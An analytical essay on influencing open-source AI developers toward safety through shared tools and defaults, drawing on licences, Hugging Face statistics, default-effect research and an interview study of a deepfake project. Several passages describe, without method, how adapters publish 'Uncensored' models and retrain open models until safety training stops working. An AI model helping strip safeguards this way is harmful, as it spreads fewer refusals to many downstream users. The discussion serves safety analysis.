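# Engaging open-source AI developers on safety through shared tools

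## Who open-source AI developers are and how their projects work

Open-source AI developers build, adapt or maintain AI software and models that other people may freely copy and change. Some are paid staff at companies such as Alibaba or Nvidia, some work at universities and non-profits, and many publish in their spare time. Because anyone may build on what they publish, their choices about a model's training or a program's settings end up in products they have never heard of. Some people who want AI to be safer therefore argue for working with these developers directly, by supplying tools they will use rather than relying on appeals or rules. How well that could work depends a good deal on how open-source projects run, and they run quite differently from companies.

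### How a project runs

Open source began as a legal idea. Copyright law normally stops people from copying a program without permission, so in the 1980s Richard Stallman and the Free Software Foundation published a licence, the General Public License (GPL), that grants everyone permission in advance. In return, anyone who distributes a changed version must pass on the same rights. *Enclosed Loops* (Choksi, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) describes two attitudes that grew up around such licences. The Foundation opposed proprietary software on moral grounds, while the Open Source Initiative (OSI) recommended sharing for its practical benefits. Linus Torvalds, who began the Linux operating system in 1991, took the practical view, calling the GPL an "engineering" choice. Anyone who talks to open-source developers about ethics will meet both attitudes.

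Both camps oppose restrictions on what software is used for, which causes trouble for safety work. The first of the Free Software Foundation's four freedoms, Freedom 0, is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the ten points of OSI's definition of open source, one of which rules out discrimination against "fields of endeavor". A licence that forbids only weapons research fails OSI's definition, however good the motive. So does a responsible AI licence (RAIL), which lets people share and adapt AI material but forbids listed uses.

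Developers keep a project in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. Most repositories are on GitHub, a site that opened in 2008 and now belongs to Microsoft. A maintainer decides which changes go in. Outsiders can propose a change by sending a pull request, which the maintainer can accept, reject or leave unanswered. An outsider who dislikes the outcome can fork the project, which means copying all of it and developing the copy separately. The project's licence already permits this, so they don't need to ask.

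Projects also depend on one another. A program's dependencies are the other software it needs to run, and tools called package managers fetch them automatically. A small change in a popular library can break, or repair, thousands of programs whose developers changed nothing. The team behind the programming language Rust therefore tests new versions of its compiler on practically all the public Rust code it can find, as Choksi and colleagues describe, and may undo a change that breaks other people's programs.

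The number of people who maintain a library varies enormously. Choksi and colleagues borrow two terms from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public* to describe this. "Federations", of which Linux is the standard example, have many contributors and elaborate decision-making processes. In "stadiums", one or a few developers do the work while a crowd of users watches. Many small, widely reused libraries are stadiums. An offer of help to a federation may have to go through committees, while an offer to a stadium goes directly to one or a few people, who may be busy.

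### Open source and open weights

AI models fit these arrangements awkwardly because a model is more than code. Training produces a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a model is open-weight if anyone can download them. OSI's definition of open-source AI is stricter. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as requiring that people can use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. Developers don't have to release the training data, but they must provide "sufficiently detailed information" about them.

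Hardly any well-known model meets that standard. In August 2026, Mozilla, the non-profit-owned maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about data that OSI asks for. Some developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI, do release fully open models, but Smith and colleagues note that such projects usually get less attention and use than large corporate ones. So most people who adapt models can change how a model behaves but can't see what went into it. OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* says that if a lab shares neither data nor code, its decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on its models.

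In its fall 2026 review, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, estimated that the leading open models were two to five months behind comparable closed ones and cost around a tenth as much in some uses. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the review, reports that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of tasks on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, against 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leader. The gap was much wider on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, where the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

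### One model, from release to application

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, a model with about 27 billion parameters, in August 2026. It drew more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, and no earlier model there had gained popularity so quickly after release. Before the release, Alibaba controlled the training data, the requests the model would refuse, the safety tests, the licence, and the model card, the document published with a model that describes its training, uses, tests and limits. Afterwards, Alibaba could still publish a better version or correct the card, but it had no way to recall the copies on other people's machines.

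Hugging Face hosts the files and decides what an uploader must fill in, what a visitor sees first and which repositories break its terms. It can take a repository down, but this doesn't affect copies that people have already saved.

An account named DavidAU then published an adapted version. Its name begins with "Qwen3.8-27B" and includes "Uncensored", a common label for models that an adapter has changed so that they refuse less, and "GGUF", a file format that suits ordinary computers. A hobbyist can do this work without belonging to any organisation, and decides what to alter, what to call the result and how much to write about it. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed what appear to be download counts of 7.52 million for Alibaba's original and 1.73 million for this one adaptation. Automated systems also download models, so the counts don't measure numbers of people,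 but the adapted version is clearly not obscure. Any safety tests Alibaba ran were on its original model, which behaves differently from the adapted one.

Suppose next that a student builds a homework helper on DavidAU's file in the usual way. The student runs the model with a free program such as llama.cpp, whose maintainers have chosen the default settings, including whether other computers can connect to it. The student writes the instructions the model receives before each conversation and decides whether to filter its answers and who may sign up. If the helper starts giving children dangerous advice, the student is the only person in this chain who can switch it off. Alibaba and DavidAU do not know that it exists, and the student may never have opened Alibaba's model card.

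### The people in the chain

The chain involves many people. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, and by late 2026 it held more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces (small applications that run on the site). Counts for GitHub depend on what qualifies as an AI project. GitHub counted 4.3 million AI-related repositories in 2025, while Stanford University's AI Index, which OSI cites, put the number above 5 million late that year, up from 1 million in 2020.

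Most models on Hugging Face get few downloads. The company's summer figures, reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, show that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Someone with limited time can accomplish a lot by finding the right few hundred projects, which depend on the kind of developer they want to reach.

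A small number of library maintainers look after code that many other projects depend on. Scikit-learn, a library for machine learning, has had more than 3.5 billion downloads, and the French government has invested in its core team as part of a national AI strategy. Smith and colleagues argue that the owners of PyTorch, a framework for building and training models, can shape the default designs, workflows and benchmarks of a whole field. Maintainers will want to know who will maintain a proposed feature once its author moves on, and a well-tested pull request is a better way to approach them than a statement of principles.

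Model adapters take a released model and retrain it, merge it with others, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware (usually called quantizing). People have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Hugging Face's spring review (2026) found that independent or unaffiliated developers went from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and concluded that these intermediaries "now steer a meaningful portion of what typical users can run". Adapters tend to gather on Hugging Face more than on GitHub, so a campaign that works entirely through pull requests to code libraries could miss many of them unless it changes a program they use for adapting models.

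Application builders write software that calls a model somebody else made. By GitHub's 2025 figure, more than 1.1 million public repositories use an LLM SDK, a kit for connecting a program to a language model. Many of these builders have employers, deadlines and customers, and they are not committed to openness for its own sake. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Asked about difficulties with open models, 26% named security, privacy or compliance and 24% named maintenance and updates, so a good part of what worries them already overlaps with safety.

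Hobbyists turn up in all of these groups, since the word describes why people do the work rather than what kind of work they do. They have no compliance department or training budget, and nobody will send them to a workshop. Hardly anyone downloads most of their models, but DavidAU's numbers show how far an individual account can reach. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed all these kinds of developers at length about how they see their own responsibility.

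AI agents now start some of the work. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the share of GitHub pull requests that began with an AI agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September. GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories and all kinds of software, so the share for open-source AI projects may be different. On Hugging Face, agent software created about one in seven new repositories in September. Advice from a conference talk reaches an agent only if somebody writes it into the agent's instructions, but the settings of a library the agent uses will affect its draft much as they would affect a person's.

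### Persuasion, rules and shared tooling

Choksi and colleagues describe open source as the product of technical, legal and social invention. People who want to influence developers can do so in roughly the same three ways.

Persuasion can change what developers want to do, through talks, courses, published principles and polite comments on a project's page, and it is easy to try. Rules set what developers are allowed to do, through licences, codes of conduct and the terms of platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, but someone has to notice a breach and someone with the power and patience has to act on it. Shared tooling, meaning software, file formats, templates and tests that many projects use, changes what is easiest to do. Much of its effect comes from defaults, which are what a tool does when its user changes nothing. For example, Dependabot checks a project's dependencies against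 a database of known security weaknesses. After GitHub bought it in 2019, the company switched its alerts on by default for public repositories, so developers did not need to be persuaded to use it or even to have heard of it.

The routes overlap in practice. For example, if a platform refused uploads without a completed model card, it would be enforcing a rule through a tool.

Much of the standard advice on responsible AI assumes that the developer is a company. A company can put a named person in charge of safety, require a review before launch, train its staff and withdraw a faulty product. Managers can enforce all of this because they decide who gets paid and promoted. Maintainers have no such power over volunteers, who can simply leave, and nobody can withdraw an open model the way a company can withdraw a product. Smith and colleagues list among the risks of open models that people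 can modify, repurpose and redistribute them "without centralized control", though they add that closed models also enable misuse at scale. If a maintainer adds a safety check that some users find annoying, any of them can legally fork the project the same day and publish a version without the check.

Speed is also a problem. Hugging Face puts the average period of active engagement with an open model at about six weeks, with the peak almost immediately after release. A review board that meets quarterly would often reach a decision after people had stopped discussing the model.

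Company methods still have a place in open-source AI. Alibaba has managers, and it can test, delay or cancel a model before release like any other firm. According to Hugging Face, industry still accounted for roughly 37% of model development on its site in 2025. The right to fork is also limited in practice, because whoever forks a busy library has to handle its bugs and security fixes and persuade other projects to switch. Most users stay with the original because it is the one that gets updates. A safety feature therefore has a fair chance of staying in a library if it is less trouble for users than maintaining a fork.

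## The argument for reaching developers through their tools

People who want to make AI safer through shared tooling are counting on the inertia that keeps most users with a library's original version. Their argument has four premises:

1. Open-source AI developers shape what AI people build and use.
2. A few common tools reach a large share of those developers.
3. Changing a tool changes what developers do, and costs less than persuading them.
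4. A practice that enough developers follow can become a norm, which developers then expect of one another.

If all this is right, work on a popular library should do more good than the same amount of work on talks and courses, and some of the benefit should spread to projects that never use the library. Different people hold different parts of the argument. There is good evidence that common tools reach many developers, but much less evidence about costs and norms.

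### How common tools shape AI

Langenkamp and Yue's *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (2022) draws on Max Langenkamp's interviews with 23 people who work in machine learning. All of them called open-source tools a crucial part of their work. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell describe three ways these tools influence the field.

Standardisation happens when many people adopt the same technology. In 2016, several frameworks for building neural networks had a large share of users. By June 2022, PyTorch accounted for 62% of the public code that accompanied research papers. Much of PyTorch's popularity came from its ease of use. Its main rival, TensorFlow, made users describe an entire computation before running any of it, which beginners found confusing, while PyTorch let them write a model step by step. Several interviewees chose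 PyTorch for this reason, and TensorFlow 2.0 then adopted the step-by-step approach.

Shared tools also speed up experiments and occasionally lead researchers to think of new ones. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell credit PyTorch's style with opening the way to Tree-LSTMs, networks that follow the branching structure of a sentence. Finally, tools create online communities, where users become contributors and sometimes employees of the company behind the project. These communities can also resist that company, as when Facebook tried and failed to change the licence terms of React, its library for building web pages.

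The study's best evidence that tools change what people work on is a comparison between PyTorch and Fast Downward, the most popular open tool for automated planning (a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions to reach a goal). A PyTorch user can usually solve a technical problem with one web search. When Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell searched for help with Fast Downward, most searches turned up nothing, and they had to use the project's own forum. They believe that differences like this steer researchers towards deep learning, whatever its scientific merits. But deep learning also had technical advantages, and they concede that the two causes are hard to separate.

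Some tools are now very widely used. Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model definitions, covers more than 400 model designs. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), people and automated systems install it more than 3 million times a day, up from 20,000 five years earlier. By mid-2026, pepy.tech's *transformers* page showed 149.6 million downloads in 30 days, or about 5 million a day. Other programs, including vLLM, a popular program for running models, can use the library's model definitions directly, so a model added to Transformers becomes available in them too.

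Reach of this kind helps with safety only if the safety tool sits at the point where somebody makes the relevant decision. The Transformers library defines how a model's parts fit together, so changing it won't affect whether llama.cpp accepts connections from strangers. For adapted models, the right point may be a single account. According to Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, the third-largest source of derivative models on the site is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-retrain versions of other people's models. If Unsloth changed what it writes on its model pages, the change would appear on many models at once.

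Developers shape AI, but companies pay for much of their work. Osborne (2025), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, links the growth of open-source AI partly to commercial activity. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell say that large firms fund tools partly to gain indirect control, for example over which hardware PyTorch supports. A volunteer's approval may therefore not be enough to change a default, because the decision may belong to a manager at the sponsoring company.

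### Why people keep defaults

Defaults have a fairly large effect on behaviour in general. *Framing the Default*, a psychology paper, cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) that found an average effect of d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The meta-analysis covered published studies, and journals tend to prefer positive results, so the true effect may be smaller.

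The best-known example comes from American pensions. *Social Care Insurance*, a review of psychological influences on buying insurance, describes a study by Madrian and Shea of a company that began enrolling new employees in its savings plan automatically, while letting them opt out. A year after joining the company, 86% of these employees were in the plan, compared with 49% of earlier hires, who had to sign up themselves. A later study found that the result held at six companies in different industries.

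*Framing the Default* gives three explanations for why people keep defaults. Keeping a default takes little or no effort. People also treat it as a recommendation from whoever set it. And they tend to prefer what they already have, partly because, as *Beyond Standard Defaults* explains, losing something feels worse than gaining its equivalent feels good. Which explanation is right matters to a tool designer. If developers keep a safety check to save effort, more of them will turn it off when that takes one line than when it's complicated. If they keep it because they trust the maintainers, fewer will keep it in an unfamiliar library. Trust also creates endorsement risk, since users may take a helper's contribution as approval of the whole project.

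The pension result probably makes safety tools that interrupt developers look more promising than they are. An employee can forget about a pension for years, but a developer notices a content filter every time it blocks something. A safer file format such as safetensors is much more like the pension because it works without drawing attention.

Studies of programmers suggest that defaults matter for them too. For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), researchers asked developers to build a system that stored passwords. None of the developers whose instructions didn't mention security thought the task needed a secure solution. Even frameworks with good built-in protection offered it only as an option, so it helped only people who already knew they wanted it. *Better Call Saltzer & Schroeder* (2022), an analysis of two major security failures, concludes that library developers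 are "ideally placed" to set safe defaults, because application developers focus on making their product work. Libraries can also spread bad defaults. *Coding Practices and Recommendations of Spring Security for Enterprise Applications* (2020) examined 28 applications that used a common Java security framework and found four insecure default behaviours.

None of this proves that tools take less effort than persuasion. The password study also found that asking developers for security could make a difference, and adding a sentence to the instructions takes almost no effort. The argument that tools save effort depends on scale. Persuading more people takes more work, whereas writing a default takes about the same work for a hundred projects as for ten thousand. Somebody still has to keep the default working and persuade maintainers to accept it, but that means persuading far fewer people.

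It is less clear what happens when the user is an AI agent. According to Hugging Face, Anthropic's Claude Code made 24% of the requests that agents sent to its site through its Python library in June 2026, and OpenAI's Codex made 20%. An agent can read all the documentation and change a setting in seconds, so the explanation based on effort may not apply to it.

### Who hopes to change norms

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also believe that if an influential open-source community ignores safety concerns about releasing powerful systems, developers of dangerous models (their example is one that generates deadly viruses) become much more likely to publish them. They therefore want to establish cautious norms early. They offer no data showing that norms have this effect, and the React episode shows only that a community can enforce its views about licences.

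Some maintainers have tried to write down norms. Hugging Face's *Ethical guidelines for developing the Diffusers library* (2023) sets out values to guide decisions about contributions to an image-generation library, along with safety features such as a "Not For All Eyes" tag. But sharing a platform isn't enough to spread good practice. A 2025 study of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, which Hugging Face summarises, found that transparency was declining.

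Defaults are also somewhat in tension with norms. A default works best when nobody notices it, but people who haven't noticed a practice can't expect it of others. Giving a reason for the default might help. *Beyond Standard Defaults*, which is about environmentally friendly products, reports that people resist a default less when it comes with a reason. A library could print one line explaining why it refused to load a file, though this would make it slightly more annoying.

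Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025), by Giada Pistilli and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, makes a different case for shared tools. It responds to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two open-weight models that read a developer's own safety policy and judge whether text breaks it. Pistilli and Kaffee argue that safety "cannot scale if it remains proprietary", because when a handful of companies write the rules, their blind spots appear everywhere and nobody outside can see or fix them. They welcome OpenAI's release but point out that the company kept its own policies private. They want communities to help write safety tests and risk categories, and they want public registries of safeguards. Hugging Face is working towards this with ROOST, an organisation that supports open safety tools.

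Pistilli and Kaffee, then, value a shared tool largely because its users help decide what it does. They probably wouldn't be satisfied with a default that reached every project without any discussion, though people who care about reach would be. Pistilli accepts that this approach has limits. According to a Hugging Face post about her work, top-down measures will still be necessary in some cases.

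Some animal-welfare groups also plan to influence AI through open resources. Open Paws, a non-profit that builds AI for animal advocates, worries that models learn to discount animals' interests. Its *Eliminating speciesist bias in AI* proposes collecting ratings of AI models from more than 1,000 volunteers, turning them into tests and training methods, sharing the results openly, and campaigning for the major laboratories to adopt them. Open Paws is also building an open database about animal rights. Finding willing contributors doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. Faunalytics' *AI And Animal Advocacy* describes a survey in which 83% of respondents were willing to share at least one type of data for AI training. According to Electric Sheep and Open Paws' *Code for Compassion London* (2025), more than 60 developers, designers and technologists came to a one-day event to build tools for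 advocates and related groups.

It is much less certain whether the people who train models will use any of this. An open dataset isn't included by default, so somebody has to choose to add it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked for $15,000 on Manifund, a site where projects seek funding, to survey AI researchers about which tools and resources would best bring animal welfare into AI systems. Asking the intended users before building anything seems sensible, and it would suit other kinds of safety tool too.

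### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 projects use a library, and someone offers their developers an optional safety tool. If 5% adopt it, 500 projects have it, and if 60% of those keep it for a year, 300 still have it. Now suppose the library's maintainers instead build the tool in and turn it on by default. If 80% of projects leave it on, 8,000 have it, almost 27 times as many.

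The effect on harm could be far smaller. Suppose the 10,000 projects cause 1,000 harmful incidents a year, and 50 of the projects belong to people who intend harm, all of whom switch the tool off. In the other 9,950 projects, carelessness causes the incidents, which are spread evenly, and the tool prevents half of them wherever it is running. The number of incidents prevented then depends on how many of the 1,000 come from carelessness.

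| | Projects with the tool | Incidents prevented if carelessness causes 900 | Incidents prevented if carelessness causes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional | 300 | 14 | 2 |
| On by default | 8,000 | 362 | 40 |

The default prevents more than a third of all harm if carelessness is the main problem, but only 4% if the 50 hostile projects cause 900 of the incidents, even though just as many projects use the tool. The share of harm prevented is the product of three fractions: the share of harm due to carelessness, the share of careless projects running the tool, and the share of incidents the tool prevents when it runs. In the second case, this is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4%. Raising coverage of careless projects from 80% to 100% would increase it only to 5%.

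Wasted time grows with reach as well. If the tool wastes two hours a year in each project, the default wastes 16,000 hours in total. That is about 44 hours per incident prevented in the good case and 400 in the bad one. Whether the tool is worth that time also depends on how serious the incidents are, since 44 hours might be very little for preventing a data breach, but 400 would be a lot for preventing a rude answer.

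The table may still overstate the benefit of the optional tool. People who install optional safety tools are probably more careful than average, so their projects have fewer incidents to prevent. A default also reaches people who have never thought about the problem.

### Safeguards that users can remove

The 50 hostile projects would have little trouble in practice. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that users of an open model can retrain it until its safety training stops working, and that its developer can't see what they do with it. They add that similar problems arise when a company lets customers retrain a closed model.

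Defenders of shared tooling can fairly reply that defaults are for careless users, much as a seat-belt alarm is. But someone who strips the safeguards from a model can publish the result, and everyone who downloads it then gets fewer refusals by default. DavidAU's version of Qwen3.8-27B shows how popular such a file can become. People's tendency to keep defaults now works against safety, because one adapter has changed the behaviour of many projects whose developers mean no harm.

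This gives advocates a reason to work with adapters and hosting companies as well as the original developers. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers might arrange some monitoring with hosting companies, since those companies know which open models they run for customers. Such monitoring wouldn't help with a model on somebody's home computer.

### Tools that also speed up AI

A tool that makes AI easier to control may also make it more capable. A commenter on Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell's summary gives the example of TRL, a library for training models on human feedback, which can make a model safer but can also contribute to dangerous capabilities. Standardisation also speeds up AI development, which may concern people who think AI is advancing too fast. In Hugging Face's announcement of Transformers v5, a developer of the model-running program SGLang calls standardisation "key to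 accelerating AI innovation". Langenkamp's thesis, also titled *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (2022), estimates that a dollar invested in open-source machine-learning software corresponds to at least $100 of economic value.

The natural reply is to choose contributions whose safety benefit is large compared with any speed-up. The same commenter suggests an open implementation of a method that uses one language model to find harmful outputs from another. That seems easier to defend than a faster training program, and a check for malicious files is easier still. But Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also found that developers tend to adopt the most usable software, so they often choose a tool for features that save them time. A tool designed to give no help with capabilities may therefore attract few users. The best candidates are probably small safety features inside software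 that people already use for other reasons.

### Who decides what counts as safe

Critics also worry that technical fixes push political questions aside. Open fairness toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn lower the technical barriers to fighting bias, according to Brookings' *Five ways that open source software shapes AI policy*. But showing that a system makes more mistakes about one group than another doesn't settle whether a police force should have the system at all. Hugging Face's *Machine Learning in development* accepts much of this, saying that no single technical intervention is likely to deal with bias.

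A default also gives power to whoever sets it. Engler, in *How Open-Source Software Shapes AI Policy*, warns that open tools can give a few technology companies an outsized role in setting AI standards. For Kapoor and colleagues, one benefit of open models is that many people can decide what behaviour is acceptable. A single safety filter in 8,000 projects would reduce that benefit and give those projects the same weaknesses. Kapoor and colleagues compare this danger with Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that affected vast numbers of computers because so many relied on the same kinds of processor.

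One answer is to separate the mechanism from the policy, as gpt-oss-safeguard does by letting developers supply their own rules. But if the tool comes with a sample policy, the theory of defaults predicts that most people will use it, and the policy's author will still have made the decision for them. The critics' demands are mostly compatible with better tools, though. *AI as commons* calls for both democratic control of AI and public money for "projects maintaining actual tools people use". Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, reject the choice between a few powerful laboratories and open models without adequate safety oversight. A widely used default needs some way for outsiders to challenge it, which a project with a single overworked maintainer may not have.

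### Laboratories, lawmakers or the public

Even if all these objections can be answered, the effort might do more good at laboratories, which train the most capable models and can change them before release, when nobody else has copies. But laboratories use many of the same open tools. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell say that everyone from a DeepMind engineer to a high-school student in India builds models with open-source software. A better default in those tools might therefore reach laboratories too, although they have the staff to replace any part they dislike.

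Lawmakers can punish people who switch off a safeguard to cause harm, which a software library cannot do. A commenter on *Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post about communicating AI risk, tentatively ranks policy audiences first and professional groups second. The case for reaching the wider public rests partly on the fact that lawmakers respond to voters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have more leverage over AI companies than researchers do, and that concerns about jobs or children could bring them into a coalition. Anton Leicht, a commentator quoted there, fears that such a movement would drop the most extreme risks from its agenda and squander the credibility experts now have.

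*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* claims that nearly all machine-learning researchers who care about the risks of misaligned AI have already made up their minds, so more papers and demonstrations won't move them. If that is true, it is a good argument against lecturing developers but a weak one against reaching them through tools, because a developer can keep a safe default without holding any opinion about AI risk.

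The best audience depends on the harm. Shared tooling looks like a strong option for preventing accidents in ordinary applications. Laws and platforms are more useful against deliberate misuse, and the laboratory and its regulators matter most in a decision to train or release a dangerous model. The best audience also depends on who is available to do the work. An engineer who can fix a popular library may be bad at lobbying, and the day she spends on a pull request takes nothing away from a campaign in Congress.

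### What evidence could check

The argument makes several predictions that researchers could test:

- In interviews and surveys, developers who skip safety work should mention lack of time, knowledge or convenient tools more often than lack of interest. If most simply reject the goal, they will switch the tools off.
- When a tool goes from optional to default, its use should rise several-fold, and most projects should still have it a year later. Repository records can show this, including whether AI agents keep the setting.
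- Harm should fall as well as use rise. A study would need to count incidents, and to separate accidents from deliberate misuse.
- The cost of each lasting change, including maintenance and the time spent winning over maintainers, should be lower than for a talk or a course.
- If a norm has formed, projects outside the tool's reach should start to copy the practice, and developers who lose the default should turn it back on themselves.

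## What developers say in interviews and surveys

Interviews and surveys only partly support the idea that developers skip safety work because they lack time or tools rather than interest. Members of an open-source deepfake project thought misuse was largely beyond their control, and its leaders rejected a filter for reasons that had little to do with the effort involved. Developers who build on other people's models say they care a great deal about safety but lack staff, tests and documentation. Maintainers say they are running short of time to read what strangers send them, which makes it harder to offer them any help.

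### Inside a deepfake project

A deepfake is a video in which software has replaced one person's likeness with another's. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) describes how members of a project that makes deepfake software think about the ethics of their work. The paper doesn't name the project, which grew out of the first widely available face-swapping program, posted on Reddit by an anonymous user. The project's first leader copied that program to GitHub, and later leaders rewrote it and released it under the GPL. No company runs the project. More than 500 users were often online at once in its chat server and forum, where they asked for technical help and shared their videos.

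Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, nearly all of it depicting famous women. The researchers chose the deepfake project because its leaders had publicly condemned that use. They wanted an extreme case, where people were likely to have thought about ethics and could explain their reasoning.

Widder interviewed eleven members, usually for about an hour, and also watched discussions in the chat room and on GitHub. Some wrote code or moderated discussions, and others used the software as hobbyists or professionals. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, with a median of seven years' programming experience. A leader helped write the invitation and posted it in the project's chat, so anyone the moderators had banned probably never saw it.

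### Why members thought they could do little

Members relied most on Freedom 0. One leader said that people are free to use open-source software and "we can't do anything about that." He had helped to choose the GPL, but he didn't mention that he could have chosen another licence. By then the choice was hard to undo, because a new licence would have needed the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. Members didn't want to undo it anyway. A moderator thought that giving up open source would "kill the project" by cutting off free help and ideas. GitHub also steers developers towards such licences, because its page for choosing a licence lists only those that protect Freedom 0.

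The leaders had discussed adding a filter that would recognise pornographic images and refuse to process them, and a visible or hidden watermark to mark videos as fake. They decided against restrictions because anyone could delete them from the source code. Some members also thought it was wrong to force restrictions on people, since that would mean interfering with their computers.

One leader argued that a filter would do harm because people who ran into it would fork the project, and everyone else would follow them to a fork with no ethical guidelines or moderators. But unless the filter also blocked many innocent videos, the people most likely to leave would be those making pornography. A leader admitted that such people already keep quiet about what they are doing, so the moderators would lose little influence over them if they left.

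Another member thought a restriction would stop many users, because they only want the finished video and couldn't remove the restriction themselves. That seems too optimistic, since one good programmer could publish a version without it, as people who adapt language models already do. Widder and colleagues recommend studying how long such restrictions last. The project never tried a restriction, so its members were guessing about the effect.

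Many also believed that deepfakes were inevitable. They argued that the original program was already widely available, that rival projects existed, and that shutting theirs down would only cause a delay. One leader, discussing the likely use of the software in an attempt to influence an election, said that the people responsible would otherwise have used another app. Others said that laws would only drive the work underground.

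This view is hard to hold consistently. The same leaders were proud of making a difficult technology accessible to ordinary people, but if rivals are such good substitutes that the project adds nothing to the harm, it can't add much to the art and satire either. The argument also excuses every contributor to every deepfake project, even those without whom the software would be much worse, since each can say that the others would carry on without him.

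The third reason was that tools are neutral. Members compared the software to paint and Photoshop, saying nobody blames their makers for an offensive picture. Yet some also thought the software kept out people with bad intentions because it was hard to use, which means that design does affect use. One minor contributor guessed that the leaders had kept it difficult on purpose, but the leaders were trying to make it easier to use and its results more realistic. Some even hoped that a flood of deepfakes would teach the public to distrust video.

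### What they did anyway

The leaders still published a statement that the software was for ethical uses and not for changing faces without consent. They banned discussion of pornographic content in the project's chat and forum and refused technical support to anyone who wanted to make it. They often discussed a case privately before banning someone.

Refusing support, unlike a filter, fitted their beliefs. Freedom 0 lets anyone run the program for any purpose, but it doesn't oblige volunteers to help. The rule was also simple to apply. One leader had no objection to pornography between consenting adults, but he supported the blanket ban because he couldn't check who had consented and didn't want to spend time trying.

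Widder and colleagues believe these efforts had clear effects, and cite users who said the developers were doing about all they could. But these are the opinions of people who had stayed, and they can't be used to estimate how many videos the efforts prevented. The policy works only on people who ask for help and are honest about why, and it becomes less effective as written guides improve or as AI systems answer technical questions.

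A developer may also sincerely support a norm but ignore it when it gets in the way of better code. One of the leaders sometimes learned from crash logs, the automatic reports that a program sends when it fails, that someone had been making pornography. He could have banned these users, but he tried not to look, because the reports helped him fix the software and the subject matter was "not important for what I'm doing".

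### Reputation and GitHub

Concern about reputation was much of the motive. After news coverage linked the project to non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results, GitHub put its page behind a login wall, and Discord, which hosts its chat, banned some members. One leader said the public statements were a response to these measures. He also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussion threads and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would lift the login wall.

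So GitHub got a volunteer project to adopt rules that no licence required. The project depended on being easy to find, so GitHub didn't need to win an argument about Freedom 0. But GitHub applied the pressure unevenly. The project's leaders complained that a rival project linked directly to a pornographic website for technical support and apparently faced no such restriction. Widder and colleagues recommend that platforms publish clear policies about downstream uses and enforce them consistently.

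Concern for a project's reputation protects victims only to the extent that the public connects the harm with the project. One leader said he wouldn't feel particularly bad if somebody used the software for something he disagreed with, but he would mind if the result went viral with the project's name attached. A statement that gets a project's GitHub page restored also helps the project's image, whatever its writers believe. Self-interest served safety better when skilled hobbyists labelled their videos as fake to get credit for their work, and when professionals did so to attract clients.

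The study covers only eleven volunteers from one unusual project, so it can't show how common these views are, and Widder and colleagues warn against generalising to open source as a whole. It is more useful as a list of objections that a safety-minded engineer should expect to hear. A better tool answers very few of them, since an easy-to-install filter won't persuade someone who thinks restrictions are pointless or wrong.

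### Faulty code and harmful use

Widder and colleagues explain much of this by distinguishing two sources of harm. Implementation harms come from problems in code, algorithms or data that developers can fix without changing what the software is for. For example, a face-recognition system may make more mistakes with dark-skinned people. Use harms come from the software's purpose, so better code won't remove them. Widder and colleagues mention a satirical paper about an algorithm that selects elderly people for mulching, in which its inventors diligently follow the usual advice on ethical AI.

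Openness helps with implementation harms because anyone can read the code, trace a bad line to the person who wrote it and propose a fix. One member recalled that someone had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in a closed-source deepfake app, where users couldn't inspect the code. With use harms, there may be nothing to find in the code, because the software is doing what its developers intended, on a private computer, for somebody they have never met. Openness may even make these harms worse, because a person with bad intentions doesn't have to build the program from scratch.

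The two kinds of harm are ends of a continuum, because a program's design affects its use. A program that takes a week to set up attracts different people from one that runs on a phone.

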